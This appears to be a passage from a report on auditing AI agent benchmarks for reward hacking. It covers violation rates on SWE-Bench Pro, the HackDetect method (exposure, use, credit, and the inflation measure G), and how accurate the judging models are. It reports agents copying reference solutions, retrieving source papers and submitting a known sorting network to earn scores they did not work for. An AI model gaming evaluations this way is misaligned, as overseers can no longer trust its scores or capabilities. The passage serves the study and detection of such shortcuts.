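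Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, did this for more recent models. They used language models to judge 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, which their employer, Scale AI, publishes. They counted a run as a violation only if its record showed a shortcut, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection between the shortcut and the grade. The table gives the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

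| Model | Tasks passed | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most violations on SWE-Bench Pro involved finding the reference solution. The latest models' low rates are encouraging, but Luo and colleagues didn't standardise access to the network or to project histories, so some models may have had fewer opportunities to find the solution. A model that stops copying may also fail the task, and failed tasks aren't counted in the rate. This explains only a small part of the drop in Claude's rate. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the older one had violations on 24 and the newer one on 4.

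### Tracing a score back to a shortcut with HackDetect

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a benchmark's protocol valid if the agent still needs the intended skill to earn the score. The protocol includes the files and tools the agent can reach, the feedback it gets, and the grader. Their audit method, HackDetect, looks for three things in the records of a finished run:

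- **Exposure:** the protocol put an answer, or control over the score, within the agent's reach.
- **Use:** the agent took advantage of it.
- **Credit:** the grader rewarded the result.

If an agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use its contents, its score stands. If it copies the file but gets no credit for doing so, its score isn't inflated either. A score can also be misleading entirely because of the grader. In one run, an agent exploited nothing but received full marks for an empty chapter summary. Shao and colleagues count such cases as failures too.

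If the records also include a fair comparison score, they calculate the inflation as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

One worked case concerns a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the values at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. The task was to find a network that sorts 16 values with as few comparisons as possible. Researchers have already published one with 60 comparisons.

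1. **Exposure:** the task's own description identified the published 60-comparison network.
2. **Use:** the agent submitted that network, and the record contained no sign that it had searched for one itself.
3. **Credit:** the grader accepted the network and gave the maximum reward of 1.0.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the score measured recovery of a known construction instead of search. They can't calculate G because nobody ran the same task without the published answer. If the agent scored 0.4 on an equally hard unpublished version, G would be about 0.6, and if it scored 1.0, G would be zero. A system might also have remembered the network from training, and then removing it from the description would not change the score. They propose using a new problem with no published solution, so that a system could neither read the answer in the description nor remember it from training.

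### What the HackDetect rates mean

The audit covered 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. HackDetect found a problem in 331 of 494 traces (67.0%) from Frontier Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and in 24 of 36 (66.7%) from AutoLab, the source of the sorting task. No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%, and HackDetect found no problems in five.

The two highest rates measure different things. The Frontier Science rate is the share of passing runs with a misleading score, mostly because agents found the source paper and copied its solution. The AutoLab rate counts tasks with an exposure, whether or not the agent used it. In one AutoLab task, the expected results were in a readable file, but the agent ignored them and wrote a proper program. The AutoLab rate is therefore much better evidence about the benchmark's design than about the agents' conduct.

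In five groups, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, Shao and colleagues audited only traces that already looked suspicious, so the other rates aren't estimates for whole benchmarks either.

They calculated G for five cases and got values from 0.447 to 1.00, the highest for the empty summary. Two of the values came from comparisons that another benchmark's designers had published, and one came from a shortcut that Shao and colleagues built, so the range shows how bad inflation can get but not how much is typical.

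The lowest value comes from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues describe this as a comparison on the same tasks, but they did not choose which runs found the paper. An agent that searches more persistently may also solve problems better, which would inflate the gap. Luo and Peng avoid this problem because they decide which runs get the answer.

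HackDetect depends on a language model, GPT-5.5 by default, to interpret the evidence. Shao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 53 Frontier Science traces. HackDetect found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions. In the other three traces, the model answered from memory without using tools, which the audit isn't designed to detect.

Of the 31 flagged runs that had a clear label, 29 were copies, a precision of 94%. Precision would be lower on a benchmark where copying is rare. If only 10% of runs were copies and the error rates stayed the same, the judge would correctly flag 7.6% of all runs and wrongly flag 15%, so only about a third of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because it relies on 12 genuine solutions. The judge did better on a different benchmark, where it matched all 21 human labels.

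ImpossibleBench allows a larger check of such judges, because every pass is a known violation. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 judge passing runs. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the shorter problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Newer judges may do better, but these results are a reason to test a judge on long, complicated runs before trusting its count.

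Luo and colleagues checked their judges against labels that two co-authors independently gave to 39 runs. The judges matched the human labels in all 31 cases where the two people agreed. This is good evidence that the judges are accurate on clear cases, but it leaves out the eight that people found hardest to classify.

The quality of an audit also depends on what the evaluator saved. HackDetect first filters each trace for suspicious events, then gives the judge one event at a time and lets it read more of the saved files. If the filter misses an event or the log omits a file's contents, the judge may never see the evidence. The program checks that every file and line the judge cites exists to prevent invented evidence, but this check can't recover what is missing. Evaluators therefore have to save the agent's actions, the submitted work and the grader's output before they know whether they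 will need an audit.

### What each method can prove

| Method | Does a shortcut exist? | Did the agent use it? | Did the score depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines without the skill | Yes, if one passes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AcquaBench | The researchers plant one | The trace shows whether the agent saw the planted source | Yes, on average over many questions |
| ImpossibleBench | Yes, if an agent passes | Yes, in every pass | Yes, but only on the altered tasks |
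| HackDetect | Yes, if the records are good enough | Yes, if the records are good enough | Only with a fair comparison score |

Proving that a score depended on a shortcut is harder than proving that an agent used one, because it requires knowing how the agent would have scored without the shortcut. In Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, passes with retrieved fixes made up far more of the agent's score than the agent lost when Cursor sealed the tasks. In Shao and colleagues' terms, G for the whole benchmark was about 0.14.

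AcquaBench makes this comparison for a group of questions but doesn't show what caused success in any single run. Even when an agent fails in CLEAN and succeeds in GOLD, Luo and Peng treat the pair as an illustration and base their conclusions on the averages. An evaluator who needs to know what caused one important score should repeat that task many times with and without the shortcut.

Repeating a task after a repair is useful only if the shortcut is gone. In three repairs that Luo and colleagues studied in detail, an agent could still reach the same information another way after the recorded route to an answer was blocked. They therefore had agents attempt each repaired task again, then audited the new passes by the same standard as the old ones. None of the attempts on the final versions reached the protected information, and the judges considered every pass legitimate.
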